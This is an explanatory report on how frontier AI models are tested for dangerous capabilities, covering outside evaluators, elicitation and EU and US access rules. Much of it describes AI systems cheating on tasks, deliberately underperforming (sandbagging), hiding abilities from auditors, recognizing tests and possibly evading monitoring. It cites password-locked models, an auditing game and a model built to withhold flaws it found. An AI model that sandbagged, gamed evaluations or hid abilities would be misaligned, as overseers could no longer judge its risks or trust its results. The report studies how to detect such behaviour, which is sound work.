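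Cheating had mattered far less for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR found 14 clear cases in 385 attempts, and counting them as successes would have raised the estimate only from 2 hours and 42 minutes to about 3 hours and 50 minutes.

None of the three treatments of Sol's cheating is clearly right. An attempt in which the model steals the answer doesn't show whether it could have solved the task honestly, so counting cheating as failure may make the model look less capable than it is, just as counting refusals as failures would have done for Astra. OpenAI dealt with Astra's refusals by assuming the worst. For Sol, the same approach gives a figure of more than 270 hours, which is too unreliable to serve as a safety limit.

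The Codex guide was about connecting the model properly, so it could not solve this problem. METR's report gives no separate time horizon for Codex, so readers cannot tell from it how much the guide helped. METR believes its prompts and task wording can influence how often a model cheats, so the harness might still have affected the result indirectly. Testing this would require running the same tasks with different instructions.

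METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measure of Sol's abilities. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compares this to a scale that shows 130 pounds for a barefoot person and over 3,000 pounds for the same person in boots.

METR still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) also places the model below the lower High threshold. METR based its conclusion partly on the long-term trend in AI progress and partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. When METR's own measurement failed, it had to rely more on evidence from the company it was evaluating.

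### Taking the developer's word

METR had been more explicit about this reliance in its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It sent OpenAI a list of questions and published a summary of the answers. OpenAI said it had shared any technique or internal tool it knew of that would drastically improve the model's performance. It also said that it had not artificially suppressed relevant abilities and knew of no evidence that directly contradicted METR's main results.

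METR had not independently verified these statements and assumed they were true. It could test the techniques it received, and found that Codex lowered the score. It had no way to find out whether OpenAI had left something off the list. The word "drastically" also lets a company withhold several smaller improvements, even if together they would make a large difference.

METR's relationship with OpenAI gave it information that skill alone could not have supplied. Eight days after METR first got access to the model, OpenAI told it that a bug might have affected the version it was testing and recommended rerunning the evaluations. METR collected its main results after that warning. An evaluator without a contact at the company might have published a score from a faulty version and attributed failures caused by the bug to the model itself.

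METR also had access to some of the model's private reasoning. It checked a limited sample for signs that the model was underperforming on purpose and found none. OpenAI says it has given Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, similar access to test for deliberate underperformance.

In return, METR accepted limits on what it could publish. It signed a confidentiality agreement for both models, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve the report. METR understood informally that these teams would check only for confidential information, and says it made no changes to its conclusions or tone as a result of the review. It was free to publish anything that depended only on public information.

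OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on private information. If that information had shown that a model was more dangerous than its public scores suggested, OpenAI could have stopped METR from saying so, even though outside testing would be most valuable in such cases. METR warned readers not to treat its evaluation as robust formal oversight.

There is no sign that this happened, and METR's published reports contain many unwelcome findings, including the high rate of cheating and the unusable estimates. METR also said that it had not verified the company's assurances. A tester that refused the agreement would have been freer to publish, but would have known less about the model and might have reported a lower score with more confidence.

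A company could reduce this dependence by putting its claims about elicitation in writing before the test, including which techniques it tried and how much each helped. Outsiders could then compare the list with what users discover after release. If customers quickly found a much better harness, the company would have to say whether it had known about it. The comparison would come too late to change the release decision, but it would make a careless or misleading assurance riskier for the company.

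Outside testers can't answer some questions from documents alone. METR noted that outsiders can't tell from ordinary pre-release tests whether a model has learned to avoid the company's internal monitoring. Checking this requires deep access to the company's systems, which OpenAI and Anthropic have since begun to give a few embedded assessors.

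## Deliberate underperformance under each arrangement

A model may score badly on a test of dangerous capabilities because it lacks the ability, the setup is faulty, the company arranged for a low score, or the model held back. The transcript can look the same in all four cases. If an agent writes a malformed tool call and gives up, a reader can see what went wrong but often can't tell why.

### Model, company or accident

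OpenAI defines sandbagging as strategic underperformance when a strong result would conflict with some objective, and treats refusals and broken test problems as separate hazards. A model sandbags if it could do better but does worse because of what a high score would lead to. Its developer can also sandbag by arranging for the model to score below its ability, for example by giving testers a setup it knows to be poor. An honest setup failure, such as the spurious failures METR looks for, is not sandbagging because no one intended to lower the score.

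Some cases are hard to classify. If a company trained its model to do badly on certain tests, the model would appear to be sandbagging, but the aim would be the company's. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) compares a company that hides its model's abilities from auditors to Volkswagen, which hid its cars' high emissions.

Training can also make a model score below its ability by accident. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a developer that tries to remove a dangerous ability but only suppresses it. Another developer might train a model to stop refusing and end up with one that answers badly instead. Redwood Research adds that a model may imitate people on tasks where it could outperform them.

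Greenblatt and colleagues call an ability hidden from someone if a reasonable prompt would bring it out but that person doesn't know the prompt. If "prompt" includes the harness, some of o1's ability was hidden from METR until METR tailored a harness to the model, even though nobody had deliberately concealed that ability.

### Where it could enter

A developer that adapts its own model could leave out a useful setting or stop improving the harness early, and a launch date gives it a reason to do so. A list of the techniques it tried, written before the test, would help reveal this. The developer is also best placed to catch a model that deliberately underperforms, because it can read the model's private reasoning and train the model on the test.

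An outside evaluator usually has less reason than the company to want a low score, though it might hesitate to press the company if it needs future access. Deliberate underperformance is more likely to come from the company, through incomplete advice or a test version that differs from the released model, or from the model itself. A second team with its own harness could expose bad advice, and rerunning some tests after release could expose a difference between versions.

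An evaluator can look for sandbagging by the model by comparing dangerous tasks with harmless ones that need the same tools. Suppose malformed tool calls end 10 of 100 attempts at harmless network tasks and 30 of 100 network attacks. Chance alone would very rarely produce such a large gap, and a simple formatting fault should affect both groups about equally. The gap still wouldn't prove that the model was sandbagging, because the attacks might be longer, giving more opportunities for error, or the model might have a leftover aversion to harm. The gap also wouldn't show whether the company had trained the model to behave this way.

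If the model sets up its own tools, it decides which scripts to write, what to keep in its notes and when to stop. The evaluator can inspect the code and run a second model of known ability in the same harness. If the second model also does badly, the harness is probably poor, but the first model may have built it badly by mistake rather than on purpose.

### Password-locked models

To measure how well testers can recover a hidden ability, researchers need a model they know has one. In 2024, Greenblatt and colleagues trained language models to do well only when the prompt contained a password. Without the password, the models imitated a much weaker model. The researchers used the password to measure each model's real ability, then tried to recover that ability without the password.

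Fine-tuning the locked models worked very well when the examples were good. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, training on a single correct solution often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions from MMLU required a few hundred examples, possibly because one letter contains much less information than a full solution. When the examples came from a weaker model and contained many mistakes, the locked models did better than that weaker model but often stayed well below their real ability.

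Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct answers and needs no examples. This recovered most of the hidden coding ability. It worked less well on mathematics, where the locked model gave so few correct answers that there was little to reward.

A tester therefore needs permission to train the model, and either correct solutions or a reliable way to mark answers. An outsider who can only send prompts to a private model can't use these methods. The study is weak evidence on whether prompting would have been enough, because the researchers made no special effort to build models that resisted it.

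Abilities hidden by password-locking may also be easier to recover than abilities that become hidden naturally. Most of the models learned the password rule in a short round of extra training. Unlocking small models trained with the rule from the start took two to four times as much data.

*The Elicitation Game* (2025), by Hofstätter and colleagues, used a stronger lock. According to *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), by Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues, the lock combined password-locking with circuit breaking, a kind of training that disrupts the internal activity behind chosen outputs. The resulting model resisted prompting on a code-generation task but did not resist fine-tuning. A tester limited to prompts could therefore have badly underestimated an ability that a tester with fine-tuning access had a way to recover.

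### UK AISI's auditing game

In these experiments, the researchers already knew which models were hiding abilities. UK AISI and its partners tested whether people could identify such models without being told. A red team trained five models, and a blue team had to decide which were sandbagging and on which tests. Two models were sandbagging, Cedar on many kinds of test and Oak only on capture-the-flag challenges. The other three were honest, though the red team had given two of them odd habits to cause false alarms.

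The blue team had the models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), so it could change any input and examine the models' internal activity. It could also compare each model with a small one it knew to be honest. In the first phase, it spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and using probes, which are simple detectors trained to recognize signs of deception inside a model. It was not allowed to train the models.

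The team classified only one of the five models correctly. It wrote that only Cedar should be deployed, and it estimated a more than 90% chance that each honest model was sandbagging. The rules rewarded high confidence, so these figures probably overstate how certain the team was.

Prompting misled the blue team because honest models also improved with new prompts, even with unrelated text. METR saw o1 improve a great deal in a tailored harness, but that kind of improvement isn't evidence that a model was holding back. The probes correctly raised suspicion of Cedar, but they also gave false alarms, and the blue team didn't trust them enough to rely on them.

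One of the honest models, Yew, was a copy of the small comparison model with extra layers that only made it look larger. The blue team expected more from a model of that size, so it was suspicious of Yew's ordinary mistakes, such as repeating commands that had already failed. Evaluators could make the same error with a model that has an impressive reputation and a poor harness.

In the second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models on a few correct solutions. Training on a single solution raised Cedar's scores above those it reached with its password. The team identified Cedar and stopped suspecting one honest model, but it also became less suspicious of Oak and ended up classifying two of the five models correctly.

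The blue team ran out of time to train any model on the capture-the-flag challenges. When the researchers did this after the game, Oak's score rose by about 35 percentage points. The password that turns off Oak's sandbagging raised its score by only 13 points, so the training had done more than remove the sandbagging. Honest models also improved with training, and a 10-point gain in one of them led the blue team to keep suspecting it. So although training can remove sandbagging, a higher score afterwards doesn't prove that the model was sandbagging.

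Removing deliberate underperformance through training may be enough for a decision about safeguards. The score after training is a fair guide to what someone who stole the model and could retrain it might get from it, whatever caused the earlier low score.

Training the models to stop refusing recovered none of the hidden performance. The low-refusal versions that companies give to outside testers may therefore do nothing about this kind of sandbagging, though they are useful against refusals. Training on a different test helped with Cedar but did not reliably reveal selective sandbagging like Oak's.

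The game involved only one blue team, and both sandbagging models came from the same original model. The red team had trained them directly to underperform, so they did not need to reason about it. A model that decided on its own to underperform might leave more evidence in its reasoning, or it might adapt when testers tried to elicit its full performance.

### A model that resists training

Finke and colleagues have since built a model that is much harder to unlock. It looks for security flaws in code, reports those that a weaker model checking its work would probably find, and withholds the harder ones. The table shows the percentage of hard flaws the model reported when testers tried different methods, alongside results for the original model and a password-locked version of the original.

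| Model | Simple prompt | Ten rounds of prompting | Training on unrelated chat | Training on a weaker model's answers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original model | 71.2% | 76.5% | 32.0% | 23.5% |
| Password-locked model | 0.7% | 39.2% | 31.4% | 61.4% |
| Finke and colleagues' model | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.3% | 7.8% |

Persistent prompting recovered about half of the password-locked model's ability but had no effect on the new model. Training on unrelated chat made even the original model much worse, although it had no hidden ability. A tester who saw only a score of about 32% after such training could not tell whether the training had revealed some of the hidden ability or damaged the model.

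The new model's resistance had limits. After eight times as much training on unrelated chat, it reported 40% of the hard flaws. Finke and colleagues also designed it knowing the testers' methods, and they expect that stronger methods might still succeed.

The testers were not allowed to see the model's private reasoning, and would have done much better with access to it. In that reasoning, the model identified the correct flaw about as often as the original model did, then left it out of its answer. The kind of access that OpenAI has given METR and Apollo Research would have revealed the underperformance, though Finke and colleagues expect that future models may be able to withhold an answer without writing it down first.

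### A model that sets up its own tools

Setting up tools involves many small decisions, and an honest model gets some of them wrong. A model that does this setup itself might therefore have the most chances to fail deliberately in ways that look like honest mistakes. The closest evidence comes from Oak, which often underperformed by failing tool calls. The small honest model sometimes failed in similar ways, and although the blue team noticed Oak's failures, they made the team only moderately more suspicious.

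However, people had set up Oak's tools. A model can make suspiciously convenient mistakes in any harness, so having an evaluator do all the adaptation doesn't prevent them.

In Xu's experiment with self-written harnesses, GPT-5.6 Luna deleted messages that it needed. Nothing suggests that it lowered its own score on purpose, but a suspicious reviewer could easily have read the deletions as sabotage.

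A model that writes its own harness has more chances to underperform on purpose, but such sandbagging is not necessarily harder to catch, because the model leaves code that people can read and rerun. A bad harness written by the model does little harm if someone also tries a good one, but the risk is much greater when the model's harness is the only one.

It is plausible that sandbagging is harder to detect when a model writes its own harness, but no published experiment appears to have tested this directly. Researchers could take a model with a hidden ability and an honest model that seems equally capable, then run each in a harness built by an evaluator and in one the model wrote itself. Reviewers would try to identify the model that was sandbagging without being told which was which. If they did worse with the self-written harnesses, the claim would have much better support.

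### Redwood's two kinds of bound

Redwood Research distinguishes two purposes of elicitation. Human-bounding elicitation estimates the most dangerous performance a person could get from a model by prompting it, retraining it or building a harness around it. Generalization-bounding elicitation estimates how dangerously the model itself might behave if something it encountered in use triggered behavior that the test had not.

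In human-bounding elicitation, testers stand in for attackers, and the main question is whether they are at least as capable as those attackers. Redwood's example is a team of 100 full-time contractors, which probably has more people and more skill than all the lone terrorists it represents. Better harnesses will appear after release, so the testers have to repeat their work. A developer or outside evaluator who builds a strong harness is mostly doing this kind of elicitation.

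A skilled team is not enough to measure the risk from a model acting for its own purposes, because the model may not cooperate. Suppose testers get a model to complete 40% of a set of hacking tasks, and no realistic attacker could do better. Then 40% is a reasonable upper limit for misuse by people. But if the model was holding back, it might complete 80% when acting for its own purposes, and the testers' result would be little help in estimating that risk.

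Redwood describes two ways to deal with deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging. Testers can use a version of the model without refusals and argue that sandbagging is unlikely, or they can fine-tune the model on the dangerous task. To argue that sandbagging is unlikely, they might show that the model can't work out how to sandbag, that its scores follow the trend of earlier models, or that it does worse on harder tasks, as expected.

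This evidence has weakened. When Redwood wrote its analysis, it thought models were not yet capable of targeted sandbagging. By September 2026, OpenAI was reporting that GPT-6 Astra, when told to, could underperform in evaluations without being detected. OpenAI's evidence comes largely from tests in which testers told the model to evade monitoring, so it shows that Astra has the ability but not that it would use it on its own.

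Trends are also hard to interpret when the harness changes. For example, someone comparing only the published ARC-AGI-3 scores of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra could mistake an accidental setup fault in the first test for sandbagging. In the auditing game, Cedar's scores across different tests did not look suspicious.

Fine-tuning doesn't require guessing the model's intentions, but it has to cover the tasks on which the model holds back. Redwood gives the example of ten dangerous tasks, five for training and five for testing. If the model sandbags on only one of the test tasks, the training may never affect that behavior. Oak, for example, underperformed on only one kind of task.

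Trainers also need to recognize a good performance or demonstrate one, which gets harder as models become better than people. Imitating people can make a model worse, because models often work differently. On RE-Bench, a test of AI research tasks, for example, agents checked their scores about eight times as often as people did.

An outside evaluator that can't fine-tune a private model may be able to reasonably estimate the most that ordinary customers could do with it, but has a much weaker basis for estimating the most that the model could do if it is deliberately underperforming.

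### Apollo's test of GPT-5.5

Apollo Research tests for sandbagging by giving a model a reason to do badly. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, Apollo told the model, in effect, that if it scored high, some of its abilities might be removed or it might not be deployed.

According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, the model answered every question correctly on two versions of one question-and-answer test, whether or not it had an incentive to fail. On another test, which gave it a reason to score below 50%, it scored 99.6%. Apollo said GPT-5.5 was the first OpenAI model it had evaluated that did not deliberately underperform on any of these tasks.

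Earlier models failed tests of this kind. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that GPT-5 sandbagged to avoid losing abilities it needed for a long-term goal. Apollo's *Scheming research* lists evidence of sandbagging by a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. These tests can therefore catch sandbagging in at least some models, which makes GPT-5.5's result more reassuring.

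Apollo also checked the model's reasoning for evaluation awareness. On the test with the 99.6% score, 52% of samples with the incentive to fail showed moderate or stronger signs that GPT-5.5 recognized that its alignment was being tested, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. In some samples, it called the task a sandbagging or deception evaluation. Without the incentive, 0% of samples showed such signs of recognition.

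GPT-5.5 might have answered honestly because it knew that Apollo was testing its honesty, but the awareness it expressed can't fully explain its high score. Even if every wrong answer came from the samples without clear signs of awareness, the error rate among those samples would be 0.4 / 48, or about 0.8%.

It may also have recognized the test without writing that down, so the result can't show what it would do if it believed the threat was real. The questions were easy for GPT-5.5 too, as its near-perfect scores show. On a hard task, where testers don't know what score to expect, modest sandbagging would be much harder to notice.

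Apollo's test gives good evidence that GPT-5.5 did not automatically lower its score when given a reason to. It does not establish that the model's scores on long cyber or biology tasks were close to the best it could achieve, because a poor harness could have lowered them even if the model was trying its best.

### When awareness seems to fall

In July 2026, OpenAI published Apollo's results for GPT-5.6 Sol. The model's accuracy did not fall when Apollo gave it an incentive to answer incorrectly. It expressed awareness of an alignment test in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The GPT-5.5 system card gave an overall figure of 22.1% for that model, so the two reports probably used different samples, versions or measures. The 22.1% and 16% figures therefore don't establish a trend.

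Sol also often misunderstood what Apollo was testing. In one sandbagging assessment, it was completely wrong about the test's purpose in about 70% of samples. A model that misunderstands a test could change its behavior in unintended ways, and evaluators might not think to trace the change to that misunderstanding.

A model that shows less awareness of being tested may recognize fewer tests or may just mention them less. METR (2026) similarly said it could become more worried if future models showed far fewer undesirable tendencies, because the models might have learned to evade detection. This concern is more serious because OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning.

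Evaluation awareness can also leave evaluators with no usable result. Apollo declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. According to *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, Apollo cited the model's strong evaluation awareness as a reason. In May, Apollo reported that Meta's Muse Spark had the highest rate of evaluation awareness it had seen.

### Does an unfamiliar harness reveal the test?

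A model might recognize a test from its harness. Customers mostly use models through a few common products, while an evaluator's harness may have unusual instructions, odd tool names or a submit button that ordinary users wouldn't need. If a model learned to associate these features with testing, an outside evaluator's custom setup could make the task harder and also lead the model to be careful.

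The idea that an unfamiliar harness makes a model deliberately underperform is a hypothesis. Models find transcripts from some test harnesses more realistic than others, and agents in the institutes' joint exercise sometimes noticed that their tools were simulations. These findings are related but don't show that the harness causes underperformance. In Apollo's test, the comparison condition produced no clear signs of awareness. If both conditions used the same harness, as they should in a controlled comparison, the model recognized the test because of the story about high scores, not the harness.

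A low score in an unfamiliar harness would be poor evidence of deliberate underperformance, because honest models often do badly with tools they don't know. Researchers would need to run matched harmless and dangerous tasks in both a familiar harness and an unfamiliar one. Ordinary trouble with the tools should lower scores on both kinds of task by similar amounts. The case for deliberate underperformance would be much stronger if only the scores on dangerous tasks fell in the unfamiliar harness, and the model's reasoning also referred more often to being tested there.

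## Laws, standards and access agreements

For years, AI companies decided for themselves how much effort to put into testing their models for dangers and how much help to give outside evaluators. European rules now limit that freedom for the most advanced models. Since October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have also agreed to let outside evaluators work inside the companies.

### What the EU Code requires of developers

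The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", which it presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) led the drafting of the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which explains how companies can meet these duties. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the drafters said they had assumed the chapter would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. A company can decline to follow the Code, but it must then show in some other way that it complies with the Act (*Overview of the Code of Practice*, artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025).

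According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), Appendix 3.2 of the Code requires companies that sign it to use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art and that minimize both under-elicitation and deception by the model. Elicitation must match both what likely misusers could manage and how the company expects people to use the model. Suggested measures include fine-tuning the model and changing the harness, tools, prompts or computing power available during the test.

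The developer is therefore responsible for adapting its own model well. At least in principle, the Code also makes a likely attacker the "capable user" in the definition of a model's ceiling, since the developer has to do as well as that attacker would. The developer couldn't defend a low score on a danger test by saying that every company's model ran in the same plain harness. It would also find it hard to justify a harness that discarded private reasoning if its own products kept it.

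"State of the art" is much harder to define. The Future of Life Institute compared the requirement with what eight companies had reported about their tests. The reported measures included flexible token limits in cyber tests and five attempts at some questions about weapons. Both let the model use more compute, but neither would fix a harness that loses information. Fine-tuning is only one of the Code's examples, so a company might argue that it met the standard without training a model on the dangerous task.

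The duty to minimize deception weakens that argument. In UK AISI's auditing game, removing refusals did not reveal the hidden abilities, though training on correct solutions sometimes did. A company that only repairs its tools and removes refusals has therefore done little to rule out sandbagging.

### What outside evaluators must get

Companies that sign the Code of Practice must also have independent outsiders test their models. The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists two exemptions. A company can show either that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies with the Code or that it could not appoint a qualified evaluator.

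The first exemption depends partly on benchmark scores, so an under-elicited model could qualify for it by mistake. Suppose a new model scores about the same as an older, safe one only because it was tested with a poor harness. The company could conclude in good faith that the two are similarly safe and skip the outside test that might have found the fault in the harness.

When outsiders do test a model, the Code entitles them to "appropriate" access, information and time. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that the Code does not specify what this means in practice. The Code is most specific about time, setting a minimum of 20 business days for most evaluations, which is close to the month that METR estimated for elicitation.

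Evaluators have often had much less time. Apollo Research and UK AISI got under a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues found no company that had given outsiders more than 20 business days. But over a longer period, the company may keep changing the model, and the evaluators may end up scoring a version that is never released.

Where appropriate to the test, the company must also give evaluators the system prompt, information about the training data and the results of past evaluations. Past results would have been useful to METR and the two institutes that tested o1, because a large gap between the company's score and their own would have been a sign of a problem with their harness.

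### When the Commission is the evaluator

The EU's rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. Since then, it has been able to demand information, get access to models and order recalls. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported in August 2026.

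Article 92 of the AI Act lets the Commission evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. If the Commission asks, the company must provide access through its API or other technical means, including source code, and supply the information requested. The article does not mention harnesses or explicitly require the company to help adapt the model to the Commission's test, and it leaves the detailed arrangements to later rules.

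This leaves the Commission in roughly the position METR was in with o1, except that the Commission can compel answers, though it still has to know what to ask. An evaluator could have read a lot of source code without learning how much two ordinary settings affected GPT-5.6 Sol's results on ARC-AGI-3. Asking the company to list every setting and tool known to improve performance would probably be more useful than reading the code.

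The Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, already ran some of the cyber tests in the institutes' 2025 joint exercise, and METR gives it technical assistance. METR also works with several of the companies the Commission supervises, so the Commission may want other advisers as well.

### Which kinds of access help with adaptation

Charnock and colleagues sort access to a model into three depths. Each one includes what the shallower ones allow.

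| Depth of access | What it allows | How it helps | Main security cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Sending prompts and reading replies, sometimes with private reasoning, a low-refusal version or the safety filters off | Evaluators can build a harness and tell a refusal from a lack of ability | A malicious evaluator could misuse a low-refusal version |
| Grey-box | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's own examples, changing how the model picks tokens, seeing token probabilities | Evaluators can bring out hidden abilities and need fewer runs | Probabilities can reveal the model's size and design, and leaked training examples could help attackers |
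| White-box | Full view of the model's internal activity, and fine-tuning toward any goal the evaluator defines | Evaluators can look inside the model for signs of deception | Someone might reconstruct parts of the model, or even its weights |

Black-box access is enough for most work on harnesses. For example, Project Zero improved GPT-4 Turbo's performance and METR improved o1's without retraining either model. Deeper access matters more when the model may be hiding something.

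Token probabilities also save time on some tests. Suppose a model gives the correct option on a hard question 30% of the time. An evaluator who can only read replies would still have a margin of error of about 9 percentage points after asking 100 times, but one who can see the probabilities can read the 30% from a single reply. This works when the answer is one letter and the model does not reason first. A hacking task with hundreds of steps has no such single probability, so the evaluator has to run it many times.

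Information about the model can be as useful as access to it. Charnock and colleagues put the system prompt and the list of tools at the lowest level of disclosure, settings such as temperature at the middle level, and the design of the company's harness and a detailed breakdown of the model's training data at the highest. They worry that competitors could copy the harness and attackers could exploit it.

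This order seems wrong for adapting a model. Knowing how the developer's harness handles memory and tool calls would have helped in more of this report's cases than seeing token probabilities. Sharing this information may also be a small burden for the company, since OpenAI already publishes the code for Codex. A company that keeps its harness secret could still tell evaluators which tool format and memory settings to use with the model.

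Charnock and colleagues combine access, information and time into three levels and match these to the Code's wording. In their reading, black-box access with basic information is the minimum a signatory must provide, grey-box access is the state of the art, and white-box access goes beyond it. They based this on public information and accept that others may read the Code differently. If they are right about the minimum, an outside evaluator could meet the Code's terms without being able to fine-tune the model, and so would have little protection against sandbagging.

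They think companies could safely offer the middle level of access now. Evaluators can work at the company's offices or through an interface that keeps the weights on its servers. The company can also log what they do, give them accounts that expire and require confidentiality agreements. It is harder to remove the risk that an evaluator working with several companies will carry knowledge from one to another, but working with several companies also makes the evaluator better at comparing their models.

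### Anthropic's agreement with METR

In September 2026, Apollo Research argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* that testing a model shortly before release comes too late for some risks. It cited an incident in which OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked the company Hugging Face. The problem arose much earlier in development, so tests of the final version could not have caught it.

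Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that the company had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". In *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, the Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) reports that the team's six members can use internal tools and systems on nearly the same terms as the company's own risk assessors. If so, METR should be able to run a model in the harness that Anthropic's staff use instead of rebuilding it from the outside.

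Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic gave up the veto it had held over what METR publishes under an earlier agreement. When Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's August risk report for METR, the company could block the review or redact any of it. It did neither, but the reviewers had seen only the risk report, so their review probably contained little that Anthropic needed to hide.

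Anthropic can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). It used that kind of right in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers.

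METR was allowed to say that Anthropic had made redactions and to list the kinds of evidence affected. But much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, and readers can't judge it for themselves. Deeper access lets an evaluator reach better conclusions, but it also means more of the evidence is confidential.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on November 16. Their terms differ considerably:

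| Assessor | Who controls the tests | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR | METR chooses its priorities and elicitation experiments, within one large training run and the access OpenAI agrees to | OpenAI's general terms on redaction and disclosure periods |
| Apollo Research | Apollo does its own testing with tools and computing power from OpenAI, on four agreed questions | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavorable |
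| Transluce | Transluce can use some of its own tools and tests, but OpenAI decides whether to grant further access | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Goodfire studies the inside of the models with its own software | Goodfire will publish some findings, but works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

OpenAI's protocols also include disclosure periods, which can delay publication. METR has the clearest control over elicitation because it can try an experiment, look at the result and change its method. But it will be looking for misaligned behavior rather than measuring what the model can do. OpenAI says all the initial assessments focus on alignment and safeguards, so these assessments do little to change who adapts a model to a dangerous-capability test.

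Goodfire's work may be the deepest. In January, Charnock and colleagues wrote that outside evaluators had not yet tried white-box methods on a private model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes Goodfire's help but thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI.

Critics say the program falls short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx objects that only two of the four groups seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* also says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI told NPR that there are no standards yet for this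 kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

The limits on conversation could affect the quality of the tests. METR learned of a possible bug in GPT-5.1-Codex-Max from someone at OpenAI. If an OpenAI employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve the company before discussing anything substantial, so an engineer who notices that Apollo has set up a model badly might not bother to get in touch. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so.

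Apollo Research's team of six has four months at OpenAI under *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), far longer than the Code's 20 business days. Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December. It will publish what access it requested and what OpenAI declined, and will give an unredacted report to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

### The White House deadline

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed in September, includes a voluntary pledge to work with independent auditors or evaluators. In December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31. That deadline falls a month before minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due.

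The pledge to hire an auditor does not settle who sets up the tests or who can redact the report. Each company will presumably negotiate those terms itself, as Anthropic and OpenAI have done. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI says its four embedded assessments carry out its commitments under the accord. If those assessments are enough to comply, a company could meet the deadline with a short pilot in which it decides what the auditor can see.

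### What reporting standards can do

Access agreements are easier to judge when evaluators have to describe them in a standard way. AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations. It requires that evaluators have enough technical access for what they are testing, and recommends fine-tuning access when customers can fine-tune the model. Transluce will use AEF-1 to report the conditions it worked under.

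Other standards deal with the test itself. Charnock and colleagues cite STREAM, a template that lets companies describe their evaluations more fully without publishing dangerous details. McCaslin and colleagues wrote it for chemical and biological tests. It covers how the company elicited the model's abilities, which OpenAI, in its playbook, also asks outside testers to report.

Disclosure would have warned readers not to compare ARC-AGI-3 scores from different harnesses, but it would not have made those scores comparable. If one company truthfully reports 50% for the invented model A in harness X and another reports 70% for the invented model B in harness Y, a reader who knows the harnesses can tell that the 20-point gap is unreliable but can't work out the true gap. To find it, somebody has to run each model in the other harness as well.

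A reader also can't always tell from a long description whether elicitation was good. A company might report weeks of work on prompts but never have tried retained reasoning. Irene Solaiman, the head of policy at Hugging Face, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. A team that can repeat the test in a better harness doesn't have to rely on the description.

It also helps when one evaluator works with several companies. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' private reasoning. METR was assessing the risk from agents working inside the companies, but the same arrangement could support a fair comparison of capabilities if METR ran every model in several harnesses.

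### Dividing the work

Anthropic wants its evaluators to be expert and independent, and says they should not hold shares in the company. Combining expertise and independence is hard in testing because the people who know most about a new model work for its developer. Charnock and colleagues recommend separating duties, a common safeguard in other industries, to protect companies' secrets. The same approach could divide an evaluation according to who has the knowledge and who has a conflict of interest.

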